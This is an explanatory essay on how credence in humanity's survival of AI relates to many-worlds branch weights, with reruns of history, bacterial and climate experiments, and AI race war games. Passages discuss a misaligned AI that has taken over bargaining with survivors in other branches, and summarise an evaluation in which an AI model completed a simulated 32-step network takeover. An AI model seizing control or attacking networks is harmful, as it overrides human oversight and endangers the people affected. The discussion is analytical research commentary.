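Greenblatt also considered a branch point ten years ago, when Soares was already an adult. Ten tosses might be enough to give him an extra week of work, for example by changing the weather so that he avoids an illness. A week is about a thousandth of a twenty-year career, so it should reduce the risk by one in 10 trillion. Any particular sequence of ten tosses has weight 1/1,024, so this route alone contributes about 10⁻¹⁶ to W, a few million times the threshold.

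The weak step in Greenblatt's argument is the figure of one in 10 billion, because Soares's estimate of his own usefulness would be an average over everything he is unsure about. If his work reduces the risk by one in a billion in a tenth of the possible worlds and does nothing in the rest, the average is one in 10 billion, but W could still be below 2^-75 in the other nine tenths. Greenblatt called the argument "a bit messy" for this reason. His calculation shows that Soares can't believe W is tiny in every possible world and also think his work is worthwhile.

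### Doomed worlds and contingent worlds

Soares didn't believe that. He was unsure whether the facts of computer science allow civilisation to "bumble its way into AI alignment" or make the task far too hard, and his remarks about tiny weights concerned the second case. He said his choices were meaningful because of other possible worlds, where survival depends on what people do.

The two positions are compatible. Suppose someone is 80% confident that Earth is doomed, with W at 2^-100, and 20% confident that the outcome is contingent and that their career would raise W by one in a billion. On average, their career raises W by one in 5 billion. The doomed case contributes almost nothing to that average, however small W is in it, so Matolcsi's argument doesn't show that this person should switch to working on malaria.

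But the distinction doesn't help the trade much. A person choosing a career before the facts are known can reasonably average over doomed and contingent worlds. An AI that has already taken over can find out more. If it concludes that its builders could never have solved alignment, the only survivors who can give it anything in return are in branches where the problem was just as hard, and those branches may have very little weight.

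It might also conclude that humanity came close to surviving. If the prior is 80% for a doomed world and 20% for a contingent one where W is 0.5, the probability that the world was contingent, given an AI takeover, is one in nine. In a contingent world, the branches where humanity survives have as much weight as those where it loses, so the survivors could easily offer enough in trade. Rescue is therefore most plausible for branches that failed by bad luck.

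Soares's remaining claim, which he said he hadn't thought about much, was that if Earth is doomed, it would probably take more than 75 quantum coincidences to save it now. Even if he is right, W could be larger than 2^-75, because there may be many ways to succeed. A particular sequence of 100 quantum coin flips has weight 2^-100, but if a trillion different sequences would each save humanity, their total weight is about 2^-60.

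A probability of 2^-75 is about the chance that seven or eight independent thousand-to-one events all happen. With several years left, W can be that low only if hardly any combination of seven such events, including deaths, elections, pandemics and lucky discoveries, would lead to survival. I find that difficult to believe unless alignment is so hard that no delay would be long enough. But Greenblatt's calculation and Matolcsi's examples fit a W of one in a billion equally well, and most people would still call the outcome grossly overdetermined at that level.

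### Which survivors would pay?

Soares also doubted the trade because the people most likely to pay for a doomed population are its near-copies in branches that separated shortly before the end, and nearly all of them die too. More of the branches that separated earlier survive, but their survivors are less like the people who died and have many more doomed populations to choose from.

People also disagree about whether someone's counterpart in another branch is the same person. Soares described a friend who used a quantum coin to decide who got a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would get to eat it. Someone who feels that way about a coin toss will take little comfort from survivors in a branch that split from theirs decades ago.

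He added that survivors would have to guess which doomed civilisations really existed. Their guesses would be spread over countless histories that have almost no weight, and he thought this could easily lose them another 50 factors of two, or even 1,000. If one branch in a billion survives, that is already about 30 factors of two, and 50 more would bring the total to 2^-80, which is less than a star is worth.

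Soares later withdrew much of this last objection after Matolcsi convinced him that survivors don't need to guess so blindly. The survivors run their simulations in branches that have substantial weight. They could also wait until a real alien species in their territory was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that case as their example.

Greenblatt thought help need not come from human branches. If evolved species control 1% of the universe's resources and use a millionth of that share to save others, they would devote one part in 100 million of the universe's resources to it, roughly the fraction lost to a year's delay in the last row of the table. He compared this to an insurance pool that species could join before they knew how competent they were. Soares answered that nobody shares a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour, and Greenblatt replied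 that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten. Soares also worried that the members of such a pool would tend to fail together. Even if the pool worked, that would not be evidence of how many human branches survive.

### Minutes, years or decades

Much of the disagreement arose because Soares and Matolcsi had different branch points in mind. Soares had written of survivors who branched off at "the last minute", meaning some unspecified time near the end, and Matolcsi took him to mean the last 60 seconds. Once they cleared up the misunderstanding, their positions were closer than they had seemed.

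| Branch point | What can still differ | W, if the original course leads to disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes before the end | Gusts of wind, some AI outputs | Almost zero; Soares called people at this stage "very, very dead" |
| Weeks or months before | Weather, accidents, perhaps a training run | Very small, unless the danger comes from one unlucky run |
| About ten years before | Elections, leaders, research careers | Disputed; Greenblatt's example gives at least 10⁻¹⁶ on average |
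| 35 to 50 years before | Which people are born | Greenblatt's example gives at least 10⁻¹¹ on average; Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough |
| 12,000 years before | All of recorded history | Soares doubted that it reaches 1% |

Soares did not know where the point of no return lies. He suggested it might be weeks, months or years before the end, but not decades, because over decades chance produces a different population. The last row of the table is his guess about what would follow if the present civilisation fails, based on his view that the failure would have deep historical causes.

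A figure for W can also go out of date. Suppose W was 0.2 measured from 1990. By 2026, W might have fallen to 0.01 in branches with 80% of the weight and risen to 0.96 in the rest. The average would still be 0.2 (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.96), but people in either set of branches who relied on the 1990 figure would be badly wrong about their own future.

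## How does credence in survival relate to the share of branches that survive?

One observer of the argument over Soares's 2^-75 suspected that the two sides were confusing a ratio with their uncertainty about it. The survival weight W is such a ratio. A forecaster who says "20%" doesn't know W and probably considers several values possible. If they accept the Born rule, their 20% is the average of those values, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

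### Deriving the average

Suppose the forecaster has several hypotheses about the world, exactly one of which is true. Each hypothesis fixes a value of W, measured from the present. The forecaster's credences in the hypotheses are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the corresponding values of W are W₁, W₂ and so on.

By the ordinary rules of probability, their credence in survival is p₁ times how confident of survival they would be if they knew the first hypothesis to be true, plus the same product for each of the others. The Born rule supplies the missing numbers. Someone who knew that W was 0.4, and knew nothing about how later quantum events would turn out, should be 40% confident of survival. Therefore

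credence in survival = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + p₃W₃ + …

W has to start from the present because the forecaster already knows how many past quantum events turned out.

The formula works even if the other branches don't exist. If the wave function collapses, W₁ is the chance that humanity survives if the first hypothesis is true, and the sum is the same. So accepting many-worlds is not a reason to change a forecast. But people who reject every argument for treating weights as probabilities can't use the formula.

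### A credence of 32%

A forecaster might have three hypotheses: alignment is too hard to solve in time whatever happens, it is so easy that people solve it in nearly every branch, or the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

| Hypothesis | Credence | W | Credence × W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 0.5 | about 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.2 | about 1 | 0.2 |
| Contingent | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
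| Total | 1 | | 0.32 |

This person is 32% confident that humanity will survive. Saying that humanity survives in 32% of worlds describes their beliefs correctly if "worlds" means possible worlds, but if it means branches, they are sure the claim is false, because W is 0.32 on none of their hypotheses. The 32% is an average over those hypotheses, just as 3.5 is the average roll of a die although no single roll gives 3.5.

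Their credence that humanity survives in most branches, by weight, should be lower than their credence in survival. Most of the weight has survivors only if alignment is easy, and they give that a probability of 0.2. For someone else, the first credence could be higher than the second. A person certain that W was 0.6 would be 60% confident of survival and 100% confident that most of the weight has survivors.

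### How much of the uncertainty is about W?

To see how much of the forecaster's uncertainty comes from not knowing W, give the outcome the value 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and score a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. A forecast of 0.32 is off by 0.68 if humanity survives and by 0.32 if it doesn't. The forecaster thinks these results have probabilities of 0.32 and 0.68, so they expect a score of

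0.32 × 0.68² + 0.68 × 0.32² = 0.2176

which is the variance of the outcome.

Now suppose that a perfectly reliable adviser tells them W. If alignment is too hard, they can forecast 0 and be right, and if it is easy, they can forecast 1 and be right. If the outcome is contingent, they will forecast 0.4, and their expected score is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. They give that hypothesis a credence of 0.3, so on average a variance of 0.072 would remain even after they learn W. This variance comes from branching, so no study done today could remove it.

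The other 0.1456 comes from not knowing W. It is the average squared distance between W and 0.32:

0.5 × 0.32² + 0.2 × 0.68² + 0.3 × 0.08² = 0.1456

So about two thirds of this person's uncertainty concerns claims that are already true or false. Researchers might settle some of them, though perhaps not before somebody builds a very powerful system.

### Three people at 20%

Forecasters with the same credence in survival can disagree completely about W. The three people in the table below all have a credence of 0.2 in survival, and the variance of the outcome is 0.16 for each.

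| View of W | Credence in survival | Credence that most of the weight has survivors | Variance from not knowing W | Variance from branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 80% likely to be 0, 20% likely to be 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 0.013 | 0.147 |

All three would accept the same bets on survival. But the person in the top row is sure that a fifth of the weight has survivors, while the person in the row below thinks there is an 80% chance that almost none of it does. The person in the top row also claims to know far more, although nobody can calculate or measure W.

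An example from another LessWrong discussion shows that physicists could create both situations in a laboratory. Someone takes a long random list of ones and zeros and prepares an electron for each entry, spin up for a one and spin down for a zero. A colleague does the same with left and right spins. A third person, who gets the electrons but not the lists, measures whether each spin is up or down. For the first batch, the list already gives every result. For the second, each electron has a weight of 1/2 for up and 1/2 for down. The third person should be 50% confident of "up" in both cases, and no experiment on the electrons could reveal which batch is which.

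The two batches differ in how somebody prepared them. Similarly, a listener can't tell what a person thinks about W from their credence in survival, and has to ask about their reasons.

### Evidence that moves every branch together

New evidence affects the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Suppose the forecaster at 32% hears about a new test of whether a training method gives AI systems the goals their makers intended. Today's best method passes, which the forecaster had given a 90% chance if alignment is easy, 50% if the outcome is contingent and 20% if alignment is too hard.

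Multiplying each credence by the chance of a pass gives 0.18, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 0.43. Dividing each product by that total gives the forecaster's new credences, which are about 42% for easy, 35% for contingent and 23% for too hard. Their credence in survival is now 0.42 + 0.35 × 0.4, or 56%.

W did not rise when the method passed. If the result depends on the method and not on luck, the method passed in nearly every branch that ran the test, and people there who reason like this forecaster raised their credence in survival from 32% to 56%. If alignment is too hard, their increased optimism is wrong in all of those branches.

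Suppose quantum events decide an election, and an informed observer knows that each candidate wins in half of the branches by weight. Humanity survives in 70% of the branches that follow one result and 10% of those that follow the other, again by weight. Before the vote, the observer's credence in survival is 40%. Afterwards it is 70% in half of the branches and 10% in the rest, so the weighted average is still 40%. Good news of this sort always comes with bad news in other branches, but a discovery that alignment is easier than expected need not.

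Most real evidence is of more than one kind. People can learn something about a method from a successful safety test, but the result may also depend on a lucky training run, and it can lead a government to change its policy.

### "A guaranteed 1% of worlds"

One participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion of the site's "informal many-world model" confused credence with branch share, writing that if the chance of annihilation is 99%, there is "a guaranteed 1% of worlds with survivors". That follows only for someone who is certain that W is 0.01. A person who is 99% confident of extinction may instead think it 99% likely that W is practically 0.

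Another participant had already complained about this mistake. He thought people on the site should stop writing "worlds in which humanity emerges relatively unscathed" when they mean possible outcomes, because the phrase encourages readers to believe that such branches must exist. In his view, AI could well kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present, although people much like us may survive in branches that split off centuries ago. He answered the 99% remark by listing three possibilities: humanity dies in every future branch, survives in every future branch, or survives in some and dies in others. The forecaster at 32% has assigned probabilities to these three possibilities.

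To show that countless branches can share one fate, he described a computer running a ten-minute calculation. The correct answer is 63, but a bug makes the program return 62, and running it again will almost always give 62 again. Since nobody can choose which branch they end up in, this reliability means that the answer is 62 in nearly all the branches that separate after the program starts. He allowed for exceptions, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or small timing differences affecting a program that does several things at once. But engineers detect such errors and replace unreliable machines, and they get consistent results year after year. Humanity's fate might likewise already be decided by something nobody has noticed.

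A participant with a background in quantum physics replied that "every branch" is an extraordinarily strict condition. Suppose that a cosmic ray flips a given bit with probability 10⁻¹², and that a calculation fails only if 20 stored values are wrong, each of which takes ten separate flips because of error correction. Failure then requires 200 flips and has a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. All the world's computers together, at about 10²² operations a second, would produce one such failure in roughly 10²³⁷⁰ years, yet branches where it happens still exist. The Earth is much less predictable than an error-corrected computer, so he thought some branch almost certainly survives if there is any route to survival, such as a late breakthrough or a worldwide agreement.

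This is very likely correct as a claim about what exists, if many-worlds is correct, but it makes no practical difference to the forecast. If W is 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰ rather than 0 on the "too hard" hypothesis, the forecaster's 32% changes only after more than 2,000 decimal places. *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* (2018) similarly notes that it doesn't matter to us whether physics puts the chance that the sun won't come up tomorrow at 10 to the power of −10²⁷ or −10⁵⁷. The paper adds that quantum mechanics can probably assign only approximate probabilities to interesting histories. If so, W may be defined far too imprecisely to distinguish 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰ from 0.

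The two participants disagreed less than they seemed to. The physicist agreed that people shouldn't confuse branches with possible worlds, and said that uncertainty about which model of the world is right matters more for AI than quantum uncertainty does. The critic conceded that he had picked a poor example. He gave humanity at least a 1% chance of survival, and most of his hope came from the possibility that he had overlooked something, so in the formula his credence in survival came mainly from not knowing W.

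### Is all useful probability quantum?

Calculations by Albrecht and Phillips trace the randomness of air and water to quantum noise. If every probability that works in practice comes from quantum events, credence and branch share may not be distinct, and a well-judged 20% credence might be a rough estimate of a share of branches. A commenter on *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* reached much the same conclusion, writing that the total weight of the branches with an extinction event "should be the same as old-fashioned probability of extinction".

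Albrecht and Phillips accepted that a single case where probabilities are useful but quantum fluctuations play no part would refute them. At a workshop in January 2011, the physicist Sean Carroll proposed bets on the millionth digit of pi as such a case. The digit is the same in every branch, but someone who has no idea what it is can still bet sensibly by giving each possible digit a 10% probability.

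Albrecht and Phillips answered that the randomness lies in how people choose which digits to bet on. They imagined a game that pays the value of a digit minus 4.5, the average of the numbers from 0 to 9. Over many digits, the average payout should be zero. But a player who knew pi could pick only positions where the digit is 1, and the average would then be −3.5. The game is fair only because players choose positions independently of the digits there. They attributed this independence to quantum noise, whether in the nerve cells of a person choosing a position or in a roulette wheel that chooses for them.

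Albrecht and Phillips may well be right about digits picked by a roulette wheel. The player faces different digits in different branches, and the digit is a 0 or a 1 in branches with about 20% of the total weight. But someone who bets on each of the first million decimals of pi, always that it will be a 0 or a 1, wins just under 200,000 times. The number of wins is the same in every branch where anyone does this, so quantum noise can't be the reason that 20% was a good figure to use. Albrecht and Phillips could say that noise in the player's brain led to the decision to start at the beginning, but the bets would have turned out the same without that noise.

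Even if our uncertainty comes from quantum events, the matter may already be settled. Suppose somebody tossed a quantum coin an hour ago and put a cup over it. A person who hasn't looked should be 50% confident of heads, but the weight of heads, measured from now, is 0 or 1. Albrecht and Phillips discuss a similar case, a simulation of colliding balls on a computer that keeps quantum noise out of its calculations. In their view, quantum uncertainty enters when a person sets the starting positions. Once the program is running, its result is as fixed as the buggy program's 62.

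Albrecht and Phillips also limit their claim in a way that doesn't change the formula for credence. It covers only the probability of the data if a theory is true, which can be tested by experiment and on which good scientists should agree. It doesn't cover how plausible each theory seemed to begin with, which they call a personal choice that describes a scientist's state of mind. W₁, W₂ and W₃ are probabilities of the first kind, since each is the chance of survival if a hypothesis is true. The p's are starting plausibilities, adjusted for whatever evidence the forecaster has seen, so a credence in survival is only partly quantum even on their view.

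Albrecht and Phillips discuss almost the same sum. Suppose someone knows the quantum state of two particles, A and B, but doesn't know which one a laboratory is about to measure. Albrecht and Phillips argue that this person can't get a quantum probability for a result by averaging its Born probabilities for A and B, weighted by how likely each particle is to be measured, because the quantum state doesn't supply the weights. Their objection was aimed at cosmology, where some theories contain many copies of each observer, and physicists average over the copies in this way to predict what one of them will see.

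Deriving the rules of probability from physics would not help either. *Natural Probability* (2024) starts from a quantum model and argues that classical logic, probability and Bayesian reasoning (the standard way of revising credences in light of evidence) emerge from it. But rules for revising credences require starting credences, and two people who follow the same rules can start with different ones.

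Albrecht and Phillips have a point when they say that science aims to collect so much data that the starting plausibilities stop mattering. Physicists can collect that much data about a detector, but nobody can do so about humanity's survival, so forecasts of survival will keep depending on personal judgment in a way that estimates of radium's half-life do not.

### Two huge numbers and a quantum coin

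The commenter who equated credence in survival with the share of branches that survive argued that in a quantum world everything either depends on quantum events or is practically determined. The author replied that an outcome can be determined without anyone knowing what it is. To check that he had understood, the commenter made up an example with both kinds of uncertainty.

Suppose A and B are two fixed numbers, each a million binary digits long, such as the opening digits of pi and of e. Someone tosses a quantum coin. On heads, they destroy humanity if A is the product of exactly two primes, and on tails, they do so if B is. Nobody knows in advance whether either number has this property.

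Only about one in 50,000 numbers of this size is a product of exactly two primes, so humanity would be fairly safe. The example is more useful with a property that half of all numbers have, such as an even number of prime factors. Each number is then equally likely to be fatal or safe, which gives four hypotheses, each with a credence of 1/4. The table compares the commenter's plan with a simpler one, in which nobody tosses a coin and humanity's survival depends only on A.

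| Hypothesis | W with the quantum coin | W if only A matters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both fatal | 0 | 0 |
| A is fatal, B is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| A is safe, B is fatal | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B are both safe | 1 | 1 |
| Average (credence in survival) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin doesn't change anyone's credence in survival, but it raises the credence that at least some branches have survivors from 1/2 to 3/4, the figure the post gives for two branches with independent 50% risks. The credence that humanity dies in at least some branches rises by the same amount. The variance is 0.25 under both plans. Without the coin, all of it comes from not knowing whether A is fatal, while with the coin, half of it comes from branching.

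Credence in survival also depends on what people learn and when. If the coin lands heads, the people who see it still don't know whether A is fatal, so their credence stays at 50%. But if mathematicians had factorised A before the toss and found that it was fatal, credence in survival would have fallen to 25% in every branch.

The example works only in a world with no other branching, which the commenter found hard to imagine. He expected quantum noise in people's cells and brains to change some crucial decisions within years, so over a long enough time the real outcome would be far from determined. Someone who agrees with him should give more credence to hypotheses like the contingent one, where W is well away from both 0 and 1. They still have to average over these hypotheses, because an outcome is open whether W is 0.1 or 0.9.

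## What does it mean to rerun history a hundred times?

Someone with no interest in quantum branches may still explain a 20% forecast of survival by saying that if history ran a hundred times from today, humanity would survive in about twenty of the runs. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this kind of thought experiment famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the fossils of Canada's Burgess Shale, which are more than 500 million years old. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything after that point, and letting the tape run again.

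Gould expected a very different result. Of the many kinds of animal in those ancient seas, only a few left descendants. If they survived because they were better adapted, the same ones should survive in every run. Gould suspected survival was more like a lottery among animals about equally well adapted. One survivor was Pikaia, which may be an ancestor of all vertebrates. Without it there might be no people, and Gould doubted anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again in a million replays.

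### The same start, or nearly the same

Gould described the replay in two ways that don't agree. In one place Gould wrote of replaying the tape "from an identical starting point", and in another of altering an early event "ever so slightly". Beatty, a philosopher of biology, points this out in a blog post called *Replaying Life's Tape*, and had already separated the two ideas in a 2006 journal article of the same name. In that article, history is unpredictable if the same start can lead to different outcomes, and it is causally dependent on the past if different starts lead to different outcomes.

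Beatty thinks Gould mainly meant the identical start, because Gould wanted to know whether Pikaia survived by luck. Restarting the tape with Pikaia removed would show what its loss would have meant, but not whether it could have been lost. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, think that several passages in Gould's book fit the altered start better.

The percentage depends on how we choose the starting state of each rerun. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and a marble starts one millimetre to the left of the top of a ridge. It rolls left, and if we restart it a hundred times from exactly the same state, it rolls left every time. Any other outcome would also happen in either all hundred runs or none, so humanity could not survive in twenty of them.

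To get a number in between, we have to vary the start, and the number depends on how much we vary it. If the marble's starting position is equally likely to be anywhere within half a millimetre of the original, it still rolls left every time. If we allow two millimetres either way, it rolls left in 75% of runs, and if we allow ten, in 55%, although the ridge and the original marble are the same in each case. In Beatty's own example, a marble in a bowl, varying the start makes no difference because the marble ends up at the bottom wherever inside the rim it begins.

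Beatty adds that a determinist has to treat the altered start as a small miracle, because the events before it could have led only to the original start. Quantum mechanics removes the need for a miracle, at least if quantum events happen by chance, because the same start can then lead to different histories. With a survival weight of 0.2, a hundred runs would include between 12 and 28 survivals about 97% of the time.

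What counts as the same start depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

| View | A hundred runs from exactly the same state | A hundred runs from varied starts |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic physics without quantum mechanics | Humanity survives in 0 or 100 | Depends on how the starts vary |
| Bohmian mechanics | 0 or 100, because the state includes the exact positions of all particles | About 100 × W, if the wave function stays the same and the positions vary according to the Born rule |
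| Collapse theories | About 100 × W | 100 times the average W of the starts |
| Many-worlds | Every run contains the same branches with the same weights | The branches have different weights in different runs |

Under many-worlds, rerunning history from the same state would add nothing, because one run already contains every branch. "Twenty runs in a hundred" makes sense only if we imagine following one branch in each run, chosen with probability equal to its weight.

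### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould regretted that nobody could carry out his experiment. But the year before his book appeared, the biologist Richard Lenski had started something close to it by founding twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh broth, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample that researchers can later revive. According to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's website, the bacteria had passed 77,000 generations by 2023.

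The broth contains glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations began to grow on citrate. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that none of the other eleven has done so in the two decades since.

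How repeatable evolution looks in these flasks depends on what one counts as an outcome. All twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, six evolved much higher mutation rates, one evolved the ability to use citrate, and no two have the same set of mutations. Likewise, humanity might survive in nearly every rerun of AI development even if no two runs had the same companies, laws or technical breakthroughs.

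Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to test whether the one success was a rare accident that could have happened at any time. They revived bacteria from 16 points in that population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Citrate use appeared again only in populations that started from generation 20,000 or later. They also searched 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor and 9 trillion from 60 early clones, and found no citrate users. They concluded that at least one earlier mutation had made the change possible.

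So the chance of evolving citrate use depended heavily on which generation the researchers restarted from, and it didn't rise steadily with later generations. Later work found that the ability would have given the original bacteria a slight advantage, but bacteria that used glucose better would have crowded out any that had it. Those improvements in glucose use then made citrate use harmful for a time. After further mutations it became slightly useful again, and by then rivals were no longer taking over the population so quickly.

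The frequencies also depend on the conditions the laboratory held fixed. Blount and colleagues report that other researchers have obtained citrate users by selecting for them intensely over a long period. The one-in-twelve figure therefore applies only to this broth and daily routine.

The twelve flasks also did not start out physically identical. The bacteria had the same genes, but the molecules in each flask were arranged differently. The results would look the same whether the mutations depended on quantum events after the start or on small differences already there. Biologists can ignore this distinction because they want to know how repeatable evolution is, but it matters to anyone who wants to turn a frequency into a share of branches.

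Populations that start out very different sometimes become more alike. Researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each, and fed them another sugar, maltose. The 36 populations differed a lot in how well they coped at first, but were much more alike after 1,000 generations. Similarly, in nature, four Caribbean islands have different species of *Anolis* lizard, yet each has a short-legged kind that lives on twigs and a longer-legged kind that lives on tree trunks and the ground.

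### Forty runs of one climate

Climate scientists can restart a simulated world. In the best-known case, a team at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran the same climate model 40 times from 1920 to 2100, with the same greenhouse gases in every run. The runs differed at the start only in air temperature, by less than a trillionth of a degree, about the size of a computer's rounding error. Over the fifty years from 1963, winters grew much warmer across North America in some runs, while parts of the continent cooled in others, although the planet as a whole warmed in every run.

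The model is deterministic, so starting it from the same numbers on the same machine should give identical results. The runs differ only because their starting numbers were altered. Yet the resulting frequencies are much less arbitrary than those of the marble on the ridge. Small differences in the weather grow until, after a few weeks, the weather in a run shows almost no trace of how it began. A different set of trillionths would change what happened in each run, but the share of runs with cooling winters should stay about the same.

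This works only while the changes at the start are tiny. If the scientists had also varied the ocean currents of 1920, which change slowly, the frequencies could have been different for decades. Rerunning human history has the same problem. A different breeze in 2026 and a different head of the largest AI company are both small changes to the planet as a whole, but there is no reason to expect them to give the same frequencies.

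### Ten attempts at one attack

An AI system is much easier to rerun than a planet's history. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and had AI models try to take it over, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

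Here "it succeeds in 30% of runs" can be literally true. Each attempt used the same model and network, and the attempts differed mainly because language models usually choose their next words partly at random. Someone betting on an eleventh attempt would reasonably start from 30%.

By the usual statistical standard, 3 successes in only 10 attempts are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If both versions had the same success rate, the newer one would do at least that much better by luck about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it probably was more capable. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can meaningfully change such estimates, so the rate for "Mythos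 Preview" depends on which version one means.

The success rate also depends on the conditions of the test. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected that a larger allowance would have produced better results. The network had no people defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A company with a security team can't treat 30% as the chance that an attack on it would succeed. No number of attempts on a network without the company's defences would reflect the uncertainty about how well those defences work.

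### Playing out an AI race

War games come closer to the subject of AI catastrophe, because their players make decisions for whole countries and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called *Intelligence Rising*, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. A chart drawn up in advance shows the possible advances in AI and which discoveries lead to which. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens and narrates it.

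Some patterns kept recurring. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Players tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

It would be easy to turn these patterns into a statement that some share of worlds ends in war. But several features of the game helped to produce them:

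- The chart of discoveries includes extremely powerful AI from the beginning, so the games can't tell us how likely it is that the science proves too hard, which is one of the ways humanity survives in the scheme of Cappelen and his co-authors.
- Facilitators decide how safe an advanced system turns out to be, and they don't all decide in the same way. If one treated a rushed system as safe half the time and another did so one time in ten, twenty such systems would give ten safe ones in the first person's games and two in the other's.
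- The three facilitators whose experience the study draws on also helped to design the game. They acknowledge "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".
- Most players already knew a good deal about AI. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk.

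The record of the games is also incomplete. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and drew their conclusions from those forms, reports for some clients and their own memories. They left out games that used policy options added in 2023, because those options changed the design.

The game is still useful as a teaching exercise, which is its main purpose. The facilitators say that players stealing AI models from one another was one of the most common events in all the games. A government that hasn't thought about protecting such models can learn something from that without believing any particular percentage. But the games can't provide evidence about how often real leaders would make the same choices.

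### What AI forecasters don't have

There has been only one history, and it hasn't yet reached the event that forecasters of AI catastrophe are trying to predict. They therefore have no repeated trials like Lenski's flasks or AISI's ten attempts. They also have no natural experiment like the one with the lizards, because nobody knows of another civilisation that has built advanced AI.

Forecasters also haven't agreed on a starting date or on what to hold fixed. The disagreement about the starting date is part of why Soares and Matolcsi disputed branch points. One person may picture runs that begin with every present-day leader in office and every company's plans unchanged. Another, unsure what those leaders are really like, may let their personalities vary. A third may even let the difficulty of alignment vary. All three can say "twenty runs in a hundred" without noticing that they are talking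 about different experiments.

### Starting in 1950, 2012 and 2026

Suppose a forecaster believes that humanity survives in 20% of runs in which companies and countries race to build advanced AI as they are doing now, and in 50% of runs in which development is slower and more cooperative. They think that a hundred runs from each of three dates would divide up as follows. (All the numbers are invented.)

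| Start | Racing, as now | Slower and more cooperative | No advanced AI by 2100 | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, with computers in their infancy | 20 runs, 4 survive | 40 runs, 20 survive | 40 runs | 24 of the 60 with advanced AI, or 40% |
| 2012, when a neural network's success in an image-recognition contest set off a wave of investment | 70 runs, 14 survive | 30 runs, 15 survive | None | 29% |
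| 2026 | 100 runs, 20 survive | None | None | 20% |

The forecaster's opinions about AI are the same in every row. The figure falls from 40% to 20% only because the later starts hold more of history fixed. The 1950 figure also depends on whether the 40 runs without advanced AI count as survival. If they do, it rises to 64%.

All of these answers may be correct, but a person deciding what to do now needs the 2026 figure, just as they need W measured from the present. If they start with the runs from 1950 and keep only those that match what they know, the 20 racing runs remain. Of these, 4 survive, which is again 20%.

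The 2026 figure still depends on what stays fixed. Suppose the forecaster arrived at 20% by giving 60% credence to alignment being too hard for anyone to solve during a race, and 40% to its being manageable, in which case humanity survives in half of all runs. If we could restart the world from 2026 a hundred times, the difficulty of alignment would be the same each time, so we would see either no survivals or about fifty. To see about twenty, we would have to pick the difficulty again at random before each run, with a 60% chance of its being too hard, and restarting the actual world wouldn't do that.

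## Should the existence of surviving branches change hopes or decisions?

Imagined reruns of history can't help or harm anyone, but if many-worlds is correct, other branches are real, and humanity very probably survives in some of them. Some people have concluded that they can expect to survive personally, that society should settle big decisions with quantum coins, or that ethics needs rewriting. All three ideas depend on many-worlds being true, and *Against Many Worlds* argues that, for structural reasons, no derivation of the Born rule from it can succeed. Even if many-worlds is true, its practical consequences are much smaller than they first appear.

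### Quantum immortality

The physicist Euan Squires described a version of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement decides whether the gun fires. Each round produces one branch where the player is dead and one where the player is alive. Since nobody experiences being dead, some people argue that the player should expect to find themselves alive after any number of rounds, an idea known as quantum immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien, 2025) counts the physicist Max Tegmark among those who accept it. Carroll, Papineau and Wallace reject it, though they are sympathetic to many-worlds.

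Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and global catastrophes, and the economist James Miller have applied the idea to AI. In *Quantum Immortality*, they imagine someone who guesses the tenth digit of pi and goes to sleep. Seven quantum coins are then flipped. The sleeper wakes if the guess was right or all seven coins came up heads, and otherwise dies without waking.

If 1,280 people played this game, each with a digit they didn't know, about 128 would guess correctly and wake up. The other 1,152 would each survive in branches with 1/128 of the weight, equivalent to nine people in total. So 128 of every 137 survivors, or about 93%, would have guessed correctly. Anyone who woke up should be about 93% confident that their guess was right.

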